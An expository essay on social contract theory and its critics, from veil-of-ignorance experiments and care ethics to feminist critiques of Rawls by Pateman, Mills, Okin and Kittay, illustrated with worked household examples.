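Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their students' choices have some ethical standing, because people who don't know what they will be paid have a reason to be fair to everyone. Yet impartial people can still choose badly. If five students voted for a society that enslaved one person in a thousand because they liked the odds, slavery would still be unjust. People may also misjudge the odds, and *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that biases in how people think about uncertain risks affect their choices behind the veil. The experiments are better evidence about what people could live with than about what is just. Rawls says the parties must consider what they could live with, and a guaranteed minimum seems to do well by that standard.

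### Imagined choices in moral dilemmas

Psychologists have also used the veil to study particular moral problems. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first said what they would want in a dilemma if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, and then responded to an ordinary version of the same dilemma. The dilemmas included a medical emergency, self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. People who had first imagined the veil were more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall. The researchers found that neither thinking about probabilities nor taking other people's perspectives in general explained the effect.

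In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked who should get a ventilator if hospitals ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, participants became more willing to save younger patients when they imagined not knowing their own age. Older participants had opposed favouring the young, and the exercise reversed their view. This is good evidence that the veil can correct people's bias towards themselves.

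Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. But many of these dilemmas cannot show whether people are following Rawls or Harsanyi. Suppose a doctor can save either one patient or five. Somebody dies either way, so the worst outcome is equally bad and maximin favours neither choice. Rawls's rule for ties is to compare the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on, which favours saving five, as Harsanyi's principle does. In the ventilator case, a patient who dies at 25 has lived much less than one who dies at 80, so concern for the worst off might favour the young as well. A proper test needs a choice in which raising the average makes the worst position worse, as in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments.

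People also seem to imagine agreements without being prompted. In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues argue that we sometimes decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining what the people affected would have agreed to. They call this *virtual bargaining* and report moral judgments that neither fixed rules nor a simple comparison of outcomes can explain.

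Suppose nobody in Ruth's house is allowed into anyone else's bedroom. Tom is away, and water is dripping through the ceiling below his room. Most people would think that Ruth may go in to turn off the tap, because Tom would obviously agree, but not to borrow his guitar, even if she would enjoy it more than he would mind. They are imagining Tom as he is, with his own interests and belongings, so their reasoning is closer to Gauthier's bargaining than to Rawls's veil. It is also much easier to guess what Tom would say about a leak than what millions of people with different religions and politics would say about taxes.

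### Gaus: several acceptable answers

Rawls gets a single answer by hiding the facts that make people disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that only an implausible degree of abstraction could produce a result this definite. Gaus lets people keep their moral and religious disagreements and asks how each person would rank the possible rules, including having no common rule. A rule is acceptable only if everybody prefers it to having none.

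Suppose three citizens rank Dana's three societies like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asha**, who cares most about equality | B | C | No common rules | A |
| **Colin**, who thinks people should keep what they earn | A | C | B | No common rules |
| **Mei**, who cares about average well-being | C | A | B | No common rules |

A is ruled out because Asha would rather have no common rules than live under it. All three can accept B or C, but Asha prefers B while Colin and Mei prefer C, and nothing in their reasoning requires any of them to give way. Gaus thinks societies gradually settle on one of the acceptable rules. As more people follow a rule, the others have more reason to follow it too, much as drivers have reason to keep to the side of the road most people already use.

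This seems more realistic than expecting everyone to reason their way to the same principles, but the range of acceptable rules depends heavily on how bad it would be to have none. If life without common rules were bad enough, Asha would have to accept A as well. If Colin would rather have no tax law than one that took any of his earnings, he could veto B and C, unless Gaus could show that his objection was unreasonable.

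## Can a contract theory speak of love, friendship and care?

Asha, Colin and Mei could live under the same tax law without ever meeting. The relationships that matter most to people are seldom like that. A father gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby, although he never agreed to and does not expect the baby to repay him. Critics, many of them feminist philosophers, think contract theories go wrong about relationships of this kind. They make three separate charges:

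- Contract theories leave out love, friendship and care.
- They misdescribe these relationships by treating parents and friends as if they were bargaining.
- Every contract depends on care that somebody gave earlier, which no contract can explain.

A theory of taxation may have good reason to leave out friendship, but that would not excuse a theory that treated friends as traders. So a reply to the charge that a theory omits friendship may not answer the charge that it misdescribes friendship.

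### Jake, Amy and the stolen drug

Much of this criticism draws on *In a Different Voice* (1982) by the American psychologist Carol Gilligan. Her mentor at Harvard, Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that people's moral reasoning develops towards universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. In one of his test cases, a man called Heinz has a sick wife who will die without an overpriced drug, and children have to say whether he should steal it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes two children's answers. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug, treating the case like a maths problem in which the right to life outweighs the right to property. Amy worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and she was confident that the druggist would help once somebody explained the situation.

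Gilligan argued that Amy was no less mature than Jake. Amy was thinking about how to maintain the relationships among the people involved, which earned few points on Kohlberg's scale. Philosophers developed this idea into the *ethics of care*, a family of moral theories that starts from relations of dependence and attention to particular people.

Gilligan said that the two ways of thinking were distinguished by theme rather than sex, but she also reported that care would nearly have disappeared from her studies without the women. Later research has found only a small difference. When Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of many studies in 2000, women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on reasoning about care. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average woman scores higher than about 61% of men, a difference far too small to make care a women's morality. Amy's way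 of thinking could still be a good one even if boys used it just as often.

### Held's mothering person and child

The American philosopher Virginia Held asks what we would think of society if we started from a mother and child instead of two traders. She uses the term "mothering person" because a man can do the work too. In *Non-contractual Society*, Held (1987) complains that contemporary society is "in the grip of contractual thinking". The leading theories of rationality assume that people are independent and care only about themselves, or at least take no interest in one another, and then argue that such people would often be rational to make contracts.

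The blog post *Economic Man and Parenting* (2016) summarises six features of this relationship from a later version of Held's argument. The table compares them with those of an ordinary bargain.

| | Bargaining adults | A mothering person and a child |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Either can turn down the deal | The child never chose the relationship, and the adult cannot treat it as optional once the child is born |
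| **Replaceability** | A buyer can go to another seller with the same goods | Neither can exchange the other for somebody just as good |
| **Equality** | Both have the same legal rights | They have different rights, but each matters as much as the other |
| **Obligation** | Beyond what they agreed, they can mostly leave each other alone | Leaving a baby alone would kill it |
| **Privacy** | Each can normally keep the other at a distance | Each makes constant demands on the other |
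| **Power** | Each uses it to get better terms | The adult uses it to help the child become responsible and independent |

Held's point about equality is that people can deserve equal consideration without having the same rights. Small children, for example, deserve as much consideration as their parents but shouldn't be able to outvote them on bedtime. Contract theorists tend to overlook this when they imagine everyone as an independent adult. Her point about power also counts against Hobbes, who thought people were roughly equal because anyone could kill anyone. A sick baby has power over its parents because it can keep them up all night, even though it can't threaten them.

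Parents do not usually think of care as a loan either. Held cites the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who says that in survey after survey, 80 to 90 per cent of old people do not want to be a burden on their children. This reluctance would be strange if they had raised their children under a contract that entitled them to care in return.

Some of the contrasts are less sharp than they look. Adoptive parents choose a particular child and sign papers, and someone who commissions a portrait may not accept a different painter. But it is implausible that a child agreed to anything, though Hobbes comes close to saying so. He reasons that a mother could have left her baby to die, so if she feeds it, it owes her its life and must obey her. Held's description fits the relationship far better, so the charge of misdescription succeeds against Hobbes.

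This charge is weaker against Rawls. His mutually disinterested parties choose principles only for institutions, and he never suggests that a mother should think about her son as one chooser thinks about another. Held's conclusion is also fairly moderate. She doubts that morality should rest on any single kind of relationship, and she proposes different approaches for law, economic life and the family. A follower of Rawls could accept that, unless it meant that justice had no place in the family.

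### Trust before promises

Held denies that contracts are a good model for the family. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argues that they are not even the basic case of people relying on one another. On her account, you trust someone when you let them look after something you care about, with some freedom to judge how. Trusting them makes you vulnerable to ill will you do not expect. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will.

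A baby trusts people before it knows what a promise is. Baier thinks some of this trust must be innate, since a newborn that treated its mother's milk as poison would not survive. The baby does not decide to trust and could not say what it is trusting anyone to do. People can trust without choosing to or even realising it, but it makes little sense to speak of a contract that nobody chose or knew about.

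Baier regards promises as an ingenious invention for a special purpose. People normally can't decide to trust a stranger just because he says "Trust me". A promise lets them do so for a limited time and on a limited matter, because it spells out what each side expects and breaking it carries a penalty. Promises therefore suit wary adults of roughly equal power who want to trade without much risk. An infant, by contrast, risks about as much as anyone can and has much more to gain than these adults do.

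Even adults who could make contracts often trust each other in ways no contract mentions. Baier lets a plumber into her basement without first making him promise not to plant explosives there. She also imagines a man who has promised to help her move house and arrives on time, leaving his suddenly ill mother to look after herself. Baier would not accept another promise from him, because he lacks the judgment to know when he should break one.

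A contract theorist might suggest that parents and children have an unspoken deal: the parents provide care now and receive it in old age. Baier answers that either may die before then. If a father learned that he or his daughter would die within ten years, he would still owe her the same care until then. This seems decisive, because under a deal he would have a reason to cut back once he knew that she could never repay him.

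Baier also thinks philosophers paid so little attention to trust because most of the great moral theorists had few adult dealings with women. Her list of these theorists puts "gays" beside misogynists and clerics. *Annette Baier, Michel Foucault, and the Future of Feminist Philosophy* (2025) criticises these remarks as homophobic. They also add nothing to her argument, since the truth of a theory doesn't depend on whether the theorist married or had children.

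### Does every contract depend on earlier care?

Baier says that people could not have begun exchanging promises with strangers unless they already trusted friends and family. Held (2006) makes the more general point in *The Ethics of Care* that nobody would be alive if no one had cared for them as a child. Hobbes, by contrast, once asked his readers to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another.

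A contract theorist can reply that the calculus does not have to explain child-rearing, even though Newton's mother had to feed him before he could invent it. This is a good reply if the contract is only supposed to show that certain rules are fair, because rules can be fair even though everyone who follows them once depended on someone's care.

It is less helpful to Hobbes and Gauthier, who also want to show how people who start out self-interested could come to cooperate. Gauthier in particular had trouble explaining how cooperation could start. Baier offers a way round this by having people begin with trust as infants and learn later whom to distrust, because she thinks trust is much easier to maintain than to start. If she is right, Hobbes and Gauthier made the problem harder than it is by leaving out childhood.

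In the last part of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that children come to love their parents because the parents loved them first, and that their sense of justice eventually grows out of such attachments. He therefore openly relies on care to produce citizens who will keep to the agreement, so he has to say what a just society owes the people who provide that care.

### Scanlon: part of morality, with room for friends

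Baier thinks Hobbes, Kant and Rawls have all helped us see how we stand towards strangers who are much like ourselves, and she objects only that this is not the whole of morality. Scanlon can agree, since his contractualism, as the online encyclopedia Politika explains, covers the part of morality in which people make legitimate demands on one another, which he calls "what we owe to each other". He separates this from the value of things like art and science. According to The New York Review of Books, he holds that these values cannot in themselves give anyone a reason to reject a moral principle and do not normally override what we owe to each other.

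To apply Scanlon's test, we compare the burdens that different principles would place on people. Suppose a man wants to practise the drums at midnight. A principle that allows this would keep his neighbours awake, while one that forbids it would make him practise earlier. The neighbours' burden is heavier, so they can reasonably reject the first principle, and he cannot reasonably reject the second. This holds even if one neighbour loves the drums. Purdy (2023) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism* that only *generic* reasons count, meaning reasons people have because of their situation rather than their individual tastes.

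On this view, people do not need a moral principle to tell them to be kind to their friends. Hurka, in *Value and Friendship* (2014), quotes Scanlon as saying that someone who values friendship sees reasons "to do those things that are involved in being a good friend", such as being loyal and staying in touch. She would not betray one friend to gain three others. She visits a friend in hospital because he is ill and he is her friend. Scanlon therefore does not treat friends as bargainers, and the charge of misdescription largely does not apply to him.

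Scanlon's principles still have to leave room for friendship, since people could reasonably reject a principle that required them to be strictly neutral between friends and strangers. The principles also limit what friends may do for each other. Scanlon imagines that you need a kidney and have a friend who would steal one from a stranger for you. He thinks you would find this unnerving, because your own kidneys would be safe only as long as your friend liked you. Nagel adds that most of us never even consider stealing a kidney for a friend.

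Purdy doubts that Scanlon's theory leaves enough room for friendship. Suppose you can save either a stranger from losing a kidney or your friend from breaking a leg. Most people would say that you may help your friend, although you would have to save the kidney if both people were strangers. But you may not let an alligator eat a stranger so that you can wave to a friend across the lagoon. Purdy argues that Scanlon has no principle to explain when we may favor a friend and has to rely on our reactions to each case.

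Purdy also objects that you could save the stranger's kidney and then drive your friend to hospital. You can nearly always still do something friendly, so a principle that required you to save the stranger would not make friendship impossible. Your complaint would have to be that it stopped you from being a *good* friend, which seems less serious than losing a kidney. Purdy concludes that the test protects only "okay" friendship.

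This second objection seems to focus too much on a single occasion, whereas Scanlon's test applies to principles that people would live by all the time. Some stranger is always worse off than your friend, so if you had to help the stranger every time, your friend could never count on you for anything that mattered, which would be a heavy burden for both of you over a lifetime. A harder complaint to answer is that Scanlon cannot say exactly how much a friend's smaller need may outweigh a stranger's greater one. But nobody else seems able to say either, and the ethics of care, which asks us to attend to particular people, is no more exact.

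Held raises a different objection, that contract theorists wrongly put impartial principles before particular relationships. On views like Scanlon's, you may favour your friends because impartial principles allow it. Held thinks the claim of a particular person, such as your own child, can be compelling whether or not any universal principle supports it. This matches how parents feel. But if your child needs a kidney, the person whose kidney you want may be someone's child too, and it is difficult to see how to protect him without a principle that limits what parents may do.

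Scanlon says a fair amount about friendship, but mostly about the room it needs and its limits. He offers much less help to a father who wonders whether he is too strict. This is a gap only if contractualism is supposed to cover all of morality, and Scanlon doesn't claim that it does.

### Can justice spoil a family?

Sandel's objection is more hostile, because he thinks bringing justice into a family may do harm. Badhwar (1993) explains in *The Circumstances of Justice* that Hume and Rawls thought people need justice only in certain circumstances, chiefly when goods are fairly scarce and people's concern for one another is limited. Sandel applies this to a family whose members act mainly out of affection. They rarely ask for their fair shares, and some of them may get less, but what each is due isn't a major concern in their life together. If they fall out and start to insist on their rights,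 the family will become more just but probably not better.

Sandel also describes a friend who insists on paying his exact share of every expense and accepts favours only under protest. Sandel says he might eventually wonder whether he had misunderstood the friendship. In his view, acting on a sense of justice where affection would be more suitable can create the coldness that makes justice necessary.

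Badhwar replies that this friend does not understand justice very well. A person with a right to pay no more than her share can waive that right, and friends do so all the time. Badhwar also denies that love makes fairness unnecessary. A family of five might all dream of starting a small airline together. The parents love their three children equally but can afford to train only two. Their love and the shared dream don't settle which child should go without, and the child they leave out may well have a complaint about how they decided.

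Friends can have rights against each other without making demands. In another of Badhwar's examples, Zoe and Aleph breed tulips together, and Zoe becomes so absorbed in her grafting that she neglects Aleph and is short with him. Aleph can remind her that he expected better from a friend. Demanding her company would be pointless, since he wants her to spend time with him because she likes to. Badhwar thinks people often picture rights as weapons and so overlook this gentler way of claiming them.

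Sandel is surely right that a couple who keep a record of who made every cup of tea are in trouble. But we cannot tell whether a family is fair from the fact that nobody complains, since the person who does most of the work may also be the one who least likes to make a fuss.

### Hampton's test for a couple

Jean Hampton, who had argued that Rawls's parties do not really make a contract, found a use for one in personal relationships. Her "Feminist Contractarianism" (1993) proposes a test for whether one person is exploiting another. Taking their relationship as given, the two people ask whether both could reasonably accept the way it distributes burdens and benefits if they had to settle this by an informed, unforced agreement in which each thought only of their own interests. They leave out any burden or benefit that comes from their affection or sense of duty, such as the pleasure of making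 the other person happy.

Hampton asks couples to imagine being selfish, though she doesn't want them to be, because affection can hide a bad deal from the person who is getting it. Gauthier had already noted in *Morals by Agreement* that fellow-feeling becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to go along with practices that would otherwise be too burdensome for them, and he credits feminists with having made this clear.

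Suppose Laura and Pete have two small children, who need 60 hours of unpaid care a week. Laura does 50 of these hours and Pete does 10. Whether this is exploitation depends partly on what else they do.

| Weekly hours | Laura: care + paid work | Pete: care + paid work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both have full-time jobs** | 50 + 40 = 90 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 40 |
| **Only Pete has a job** | 50 + 0 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 |
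| **Both have full-time jobs and share the care** | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 0 |

If both have full-time jobs, Laura works 40 hours a week more than Pete. She may say she doesn't mind because she adores the children. Under Hampton's test, she has to set that aside and ask what else she gets in return for the extra hours. Pete adores the children too, and he enjoys the same home and family for 40 hours' less work. Laura could not reasonably accept this if she considered her own interests, so the arrangement fails the test. If Pete took over 20 hours of care, they would each work 70 hours a week.

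If Pete alone has a job, he and Laura work equally long hours, and she might well agree to this division. But an informed agreement would have to cover more than hours. If Pete treats his wages as his own, or builds up a pension and a career while Laura loses hers, the arrangement is still unequal. They might correct this by sharing the money and the pension.

Self-interested people do not always hold out for equal terms, which complicates the test. If Laura would be very poor on her own, she might prefer working 90 hours a week to leaving Pete, and a ruthless bargainer would take advantage of that. So "reasonably" and "unforced" must be read as barring Pete from relying on her fear of poverty. This assumes that her time and interests matter as much as his. Hampton accepts that assumption, and here she disagrees with Hobbes. She holds, with Kant, that people have worth apart from their use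 to others. Laura can use the imagined bargain to find out whether Pete is exploiting her, but the exploitation is wrong because her worth is equal to his.

Laura and her husband need to ask the question only now and then, which limits the harm Sandel might fear it would do to their marriage. They lose an evening if the arrangement passes and may have a painful argument if it fails, but Laura was working the extra 40 hours before they asked. Some couples might find it hard to go back to being generous without counting, which would be a real loss, though probably a smaller one than years of exploitation.

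### Care without justice

Critics of the ethics of care have also warned of exploitation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the earliest objections was that praising care glorifies a role that women learned under oppression, and that the women who do most of this work are often poorer and less powerful as a result. Held accepts that caring relationships need moral scrutiny. She says that too much empathy can lead to wrongful self-denial and concern for others can turn into control over them.

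Baier asks more bluntly what a community tied together by trust but without justice would be except "a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters". Her test is whether a relationship of trust could survive if each person knew what the other was relying on. If Pete counts on Laura to look after the children because she is afraid of being left without money, she would have good reason to resent this and start planning her escape if she realised it. If he counts on her love for the children, she can know this and love them no less.

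Baier admits that her test has something in common with contracts, since it extends the idea that fraud or threats invalidate a contract. She thinks it differs because nobody has to list the services each person will provide. But this may make it too lenient. If Laura is unusually good-natured, she may know that Pete relies on her good nature and still keep working 90 hours a week. Baier says that her test assumes people have normal pride, and that terrible relationships might pass it if they did not. Hampton's test works better here, because it does not depend on how much Laura will put up with.

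Adrian Piper similarly argues against Baier, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that we need the contract theorist's ideas of freedom, equality and individual rights to explain what is wrong with neglecting the contributions of women and mothers. That seems right about Laura. However well she cares for her family, she can still have a complaint, because she is Pete's equal and he treats her time as worth less than his.

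Hampton's test suits people who can each give as well as receive. Suppose Pete has a stroke, needs 50 hours of care a week, and can do almost nothing in return. If Laura thought only of her own interests, she would never agree to provide it, but he is not exploiting her by being ill. The test can still help her decide whether Pete's brother, who lives nearby and never visits, is leaving too much to her. It can also help two parents divide the care of a baby. But none of them can use it to work out what they owe Pete or the baby, who have nothing to bargain with.

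## Women, children and dependants: who is party to the agreement

Hobbes thought even a baby, which has nothing to bargain with, could consent. He, Locke and Rousseau all held that people are naturally free, so they had to explain why some members of a household could give orders to the others. Those who took the orders mostly had no part in the agreement that founded the state.

### Mothers, fathers and children

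In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes denies that fathers rule their children simply because they are fathers. Every child has two parents, and nobody can obey two masters. Men cannot claim the power as the better sex, because the difference in strength or wisdom between men and women is not always large enough to settle the question without a war. In the state of nature, parents can decide by contract who will rule the child. If they make no contract, the mother rules, because only she can say who the father is, and because the baby owes her its life if she feeds it. If she abandons it and a stranger feeds it, it must obey the stranger.

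Hobbes says that a parent's power over a child comes from the child's consent, but his argument relies on the claim that everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to whoever can save or destroy him. This supposed promise is at most hypothetical consent. The claim would also seem to give a kidnapper who fed a stolen baby the right to rule it.

Hobbes starts by treating women as men's equals but then largely leaves them out of his account. He says civil law usually gives the father power over the child because fathers, not mothers, founded most commonwealths. His description of a great family as a little monarchy includes a man, his children and his servants, but no wife. He does not explain how women who ruled their own children in the state of nature came to have so little part in founding states.

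In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that parents' authority comes from their duty to look after their child, so it doesn't require the child's consent. It ends when the child can reason. Locke compares it to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. He also argues that mothers and fathers have an equal claim to this authority. This helped him against Filmer, since a power that two people share is a poor model for a king's.

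Locke says that people who never reach the age of reason can never be free and must stay under the government of others. He can explain their claim to care without appealing to any agreement, because he holds that God and nature require their parents to provide it.

Locke treats marriage as a voluntary contract. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says that husband and wife will sometimes disagree, so one of them must have the last word, and that this falls to the man "as the abler and the stronger". He limits this power to matters of common interest. A wife keeps whatever the contract reserves to her, she can sometimes leave, and her husband has no more power over her life than she has over his. Locke also asks why a marriage should not end by agreement once the couple have provided for their children. But he would never have accepted greater ability and strength as grounds for a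 king's rule. And even if someone must have the last word in a marriage, it need not always be the same person. One spouse could decide about the farm and the other about the children's schooling.

Rousseau makes much the same argument in *A Discourse on Political Economy* and adds that a husband must be able to supervise his wife, to be sure that the children he supports are his own. In *Emile*, he says that woman "was specifically made to please man" and that her whole education should relate to men. He argues that a man who does right can ignore public opinion, but a woman must also be thought to do right, because nature has put women "at the mercy of men's judgments". Rousseau published *Emile* in 1762, the same year as *The Social Contract*, which promises to protect every citizen against all personal dependence. A wife who needs her husband's good opinion to support herself and her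 children is surely dependent in this sense.

### Pateman: what the marriage contract shows

According to LaChance Adams, in *Reconsidering the Political Individual*, the political theorist Carole Pateman argues in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that the free individual of the classic contract theories is a man who already has authority over a woman.

Pateman begins with the contract theorists' reply to Filmer, that grown sons are free of their fathers. But a man is usually a husband before he is a father, and the theorists largely left the husband's power over his wife unchallenged. In her retelling, the sons overthrow their father, make themselves equal citizens and keep their authority over women. That authority is the untold half of the story, which she calls the *sexual contract*.

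Pateman also finds a contradiction in the classic authors. All of them except Hobbes, she says, thought women naturally lacked the capacities needed to make contracts, yet they expected women to enter the marriage contract. Either women could not make contracts and their marriages were void, or they could and should have been parties to the social contract too.

Pateman's point about marriage also challenges consent more generally. Suppose an Englishwoman freely said "I do" in 1850. The law then gave her husband control of most of her property and earnings, and it treated her as having agreed to sex with him for as long as they were married. She could not negotiate different terms, and a woman who stayed single had few ways to earn a decent living. Her consent, though real, put her under her husband's command. Pateman thinks employment is similar. A worker can't supply his labour without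 being there himself, so an employer who buys his labour also buys the right to give him orders.

The marriage example shows that consent alone does not make authority legitimate. It is less damaging to the idea of a contract in general, because the wife's subjection came from the terms the law imposed and from her lack of alternatives. Where spouses have equal rights and either can leave, marriage need not put one under the other's command. A contract theorist can also use Rousseau's argument that nobody can sign away their freedom, though Rousseau did not apply it to wives.

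LaChance Adams reports that some feminists find Pateman's division between male oppressors and oppressed women too simple, because it neglects class, race and nation. She defends what she takes to be Pateman's main insight, that men could appear independent only because women looked after them. A man can depend on his wife in this way even if he never gives her an order.

### Mills and a contract for repair

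The philosopher Charles Mills makes a parallel argument in *The Racial Contract* (1997). He describes an agreement among white people to treat one another as full persons and everyone else as less, which let them take other people's land and labour. Locke, for example, treated much of the land in America as waste that settlers could make their own by farming it. Nobody signed this agreement, but Mills thinks it describes the history of slavery and colonial conquest much better than the usual contract story describes the origin of any state.

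Pateman concluded that we should give up contract theory. Mills disagreed, and in their joint book, *Contract and Domination* (2007), he tried to use it to repair past injustice. The people who choose principles in his version of the contract do not know their own race, but they know that their society has a history of racial oppression.

Suppose the average household in one racial group has £200,000 and the average household in another has £20,000, because until last year the law barred the second group from owning houses. Equal rights alone would leave a large gap for generations. Someone who did not know which group they belonged to would want some compensation as well. This reasoning answers Mills's complaint that principles for a perfectly just society are of too little help in an unjust one.

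People whom the law has robbed would have a claim to compensation whether or not anyone would choose compensation behind a veil of ignorance. But the veil can still help with harder questions, such as how much a recent immigrant should pay towards it. Mills also had a practical reason to keep the contract, because liberals already accept this way of arguing and he could ask them to apply it consistently.

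### Okin: did Rawls forget to examine the family?

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher from New Zealand, also wanted to improve contract theory rather than abandon it. Abbey (2013), in *Feminist Interpretations of John Rawls*, calls her *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) the most sustained feminist response to *A Theory of Justice*. Okin's main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rawls includes the family in the basic structure, so his theory should tell us whether families are just.
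2. He also relies on families to give children a sense of justice, which an unjust family may do badly.
3. But he assumes that families are just, without asking what a just family would be like.
4. People who did not know their own sex would ask, and they would reject arrangements that put either sex at a disadvantage.

In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls did not list sex among the facts hidden by the veil of ignorance. He also described the parties as heads of families, so that they would care about the next generation. Okin objected that this left wives unrepresented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a head of a family can be a woman, and that the revised edition provides for later generations in another way. Neither point answers Okin's other objection, that Rawls never examined the family.

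Okin thought that ordinary marriages make women vulnerable even if nobody means any harm. A girl who expects to bring up children may train for work that fits around them, which often pays less. When she and her husband have a baby, the family loses less money if she stops working than if he does. Her years at home then reduce her pay further. She would be much poorer if they separated, so he has more power in any argument. Someone who didn't know whether they would be this girl would have good reason to want different institutions.

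Okin wanted a society in which a person's sex mattered no more than the colour of their eyes, but the veil of ignorance probably doesn't justify going that far. Someone choosing behind the veil might turn out to be a devout woman who believes that mothers should stay at home with their children. She would not want staying at home to leave her poor or powerless, but she might object to a state that tried to discourage it. So the choosers would reject the disadvantages that women suffer under the usual division of labour, but they might not reject the division itself.

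### Rawls's reply

Rawls (1997), in *Public Reason Revisited*, admits that he should have been more explicit about justice for women. He still denies that his principles apply directly to life inside the family, but he also says that if the private sphere means a space exempt from justice, "there is no such thing". He compares families to churches. Justice does not require Catholics to elect their bishops, but a church may not punish people for leaving, because apostasy is not a crime. Similarly, the difference principle does not govern how parents treat their children, but the law forbids abuse and neglect, and wives have all the rights of citizens wherever they are.

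Rawls allows a traditional division of labour only if it is "fully voluntary", which is a demanding condition. Suppose a husband can earn £40,000 but his wife only £30,000, because employers underpay women. If one of them has to stay at home, the family will be £10,000 better off if she does. Nobody is forcing her, but Rawls would not call her choice fully voluntary, because unfair pay has made it the sensible one. If another couple would divide the work this way for religious reasons even with equal pay, the state may not forbid or penalise it.

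According to Abbey, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that comparing families to voluntary associations is misleading because children never choose to join a family. Nussbaum adds that the law decides who counts as a family, so the state is never wholly outside the family.

The point about children is more serious. The religious couple's daughter did not choose their way of life, as her parents may have, and she may grow up believing she ought to serve her brothers. Rawls relies partly on schools to teach her that she is an equal citizen. Abbey reports that Sharon Lloyd thinks people can learn this despite an unequal home, while Kimberly Yuracko doubts that lessons in citizenship are enough. Rawls's definition of "voluntary" does not settle the matter, because he says he has described only the outward conditions and has taken the right state of mind for granted.

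To give children more protection, the economist Hilda Bojer suggests that people behind the veil should not know whether they will be children or adults. Bojer concludes that every child should have good food, health care and schooling, whatever their parents earn. Rawls could accept much of this, since the people behind his veil know they will all have had a childhood.

Okin (2004), in *Gender, Justice and Gender*, called the debate unfinished. She wanted principles of justice to apply directly to relations between men and women at home. In reply, *Political Liberalism, Ethos Justice, and Gender Equality* distinguishes the justice of coercive law from the justice of what citizens do when the law leaves them free. On this view, a husband who leaves all the washing-up to his wife may be treating her unjustly, even though the law should not intervene. That seems right, and it means that one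 can accept Rawls's limits on the law without approving of the husband's conduct.

### Divorce and unpaid work

Whether outside constraints on families are enough depends on what they achieve. Rawls says that society must either equalise the work of bringing up children or compensate women for doing more of it. He mentions a common proposal that the law should treat this work as entitling a wife to an equal share of her husband's income during the marriage and, if they divorce, to half of any increase in the value of the family's assets.

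Suppose Laura and Pete each earned £30,000 when they married. Laura then spent twelve years at home with the children. When they divorce, Pete earns £60,000, Laura could earn £20,000, and their house and savings have gained £80,000 in value.

| | Laura | Pete |
|---|---|---|
| **Half of the £80,000** | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| **Pay over the next ten years** | £200,000 | £600,000 |
| **Total** | £240,000 | £640,000 |

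Pete's higher pay is worth as much in one year as Laura's whole share of the assets. Rawls says it seems "intolerably unjust" for a husband to leave and take his earning power with him, so his reason supports a stronger remedy than the one he mentions. Okin proposed that both households have the same standard of living after a divorce. If their needs were equal, Pete would have to pay Laura £20,000 a year, leaving each with £40,000. People can disagree about how long the payments should last, but a court could order them without telling any couple how to live.

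Rights during the marriage are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls does not say whether a wife could enforce her claim to half the income while still married, or whether she could give it up in a prenuptial agreement. If she could not enforce it, she might have to ask her husband for money and would get her share only by leaving him. Okin argued that employers should pay half of a worker's wages directly to the partner at home.

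Sharing income would also give Laura nothing for her extra child care if she and Pete earned the same. In the last section's example, both had full-time jobs, but she did 40 more hours of child care a week than he did. Cheap child care and flexible working hours, which Lloyd includes among the requirements of justice, would help more. But lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that social norms may survive even when institutions encourage couples to share the work, citing the contrast between Sweden's paternity leave policy and how fathers use it.

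Rawls's approach therefore seems to deal with problems of money better than his critics allow, because the law can do a great deal about them without intervening in the home. It deals less well with what a couple expect of each other, or what they teach their daughter to expect.

### Kittay: dependants and the people who look after them

Rawls assumes that citizens are fully cooperating members of society throughout their lives. The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to this in *Love's Labor* (1999). Everyone begins life dependent on others, and most people become dependent again through illness or old age. Somebody, usually a woman, has to look after them, and the work leaves her less time to earn money or take part in politics. As Abbey explains, Kittay thinks a theory of equality must take account of this from the beginning.

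Rawls's way of identifying the worst off makes the problem worse. Suppose Iris and Jean each have £28,000 a year. Iris is healthy, but Jean can't wash or dress without help, which costs her £15,000. That leaves Jean £13,000 for everything else, yet the two count as equally well off under the difference principle if income is the only measure. If Jean's sister gave up her job to help her without pay, an official might record the sister as someone who had chosen not to work.

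Kittay suggests that Rawls could treat the ability to care for others as one of the basic moral powers of citizens, or count dependants and their carers among the worst off. She also suggests adding a third principle of justice, which begins "To each according to his or her need for care". Under this principle, each person would provide care according to their capacity, and those who did would receive public support. If that meant the state could make people work as carers, it would conflict with their freedom to choose their occupation. The principle is more attractive if people who do not provide care can contribute through their taxes.

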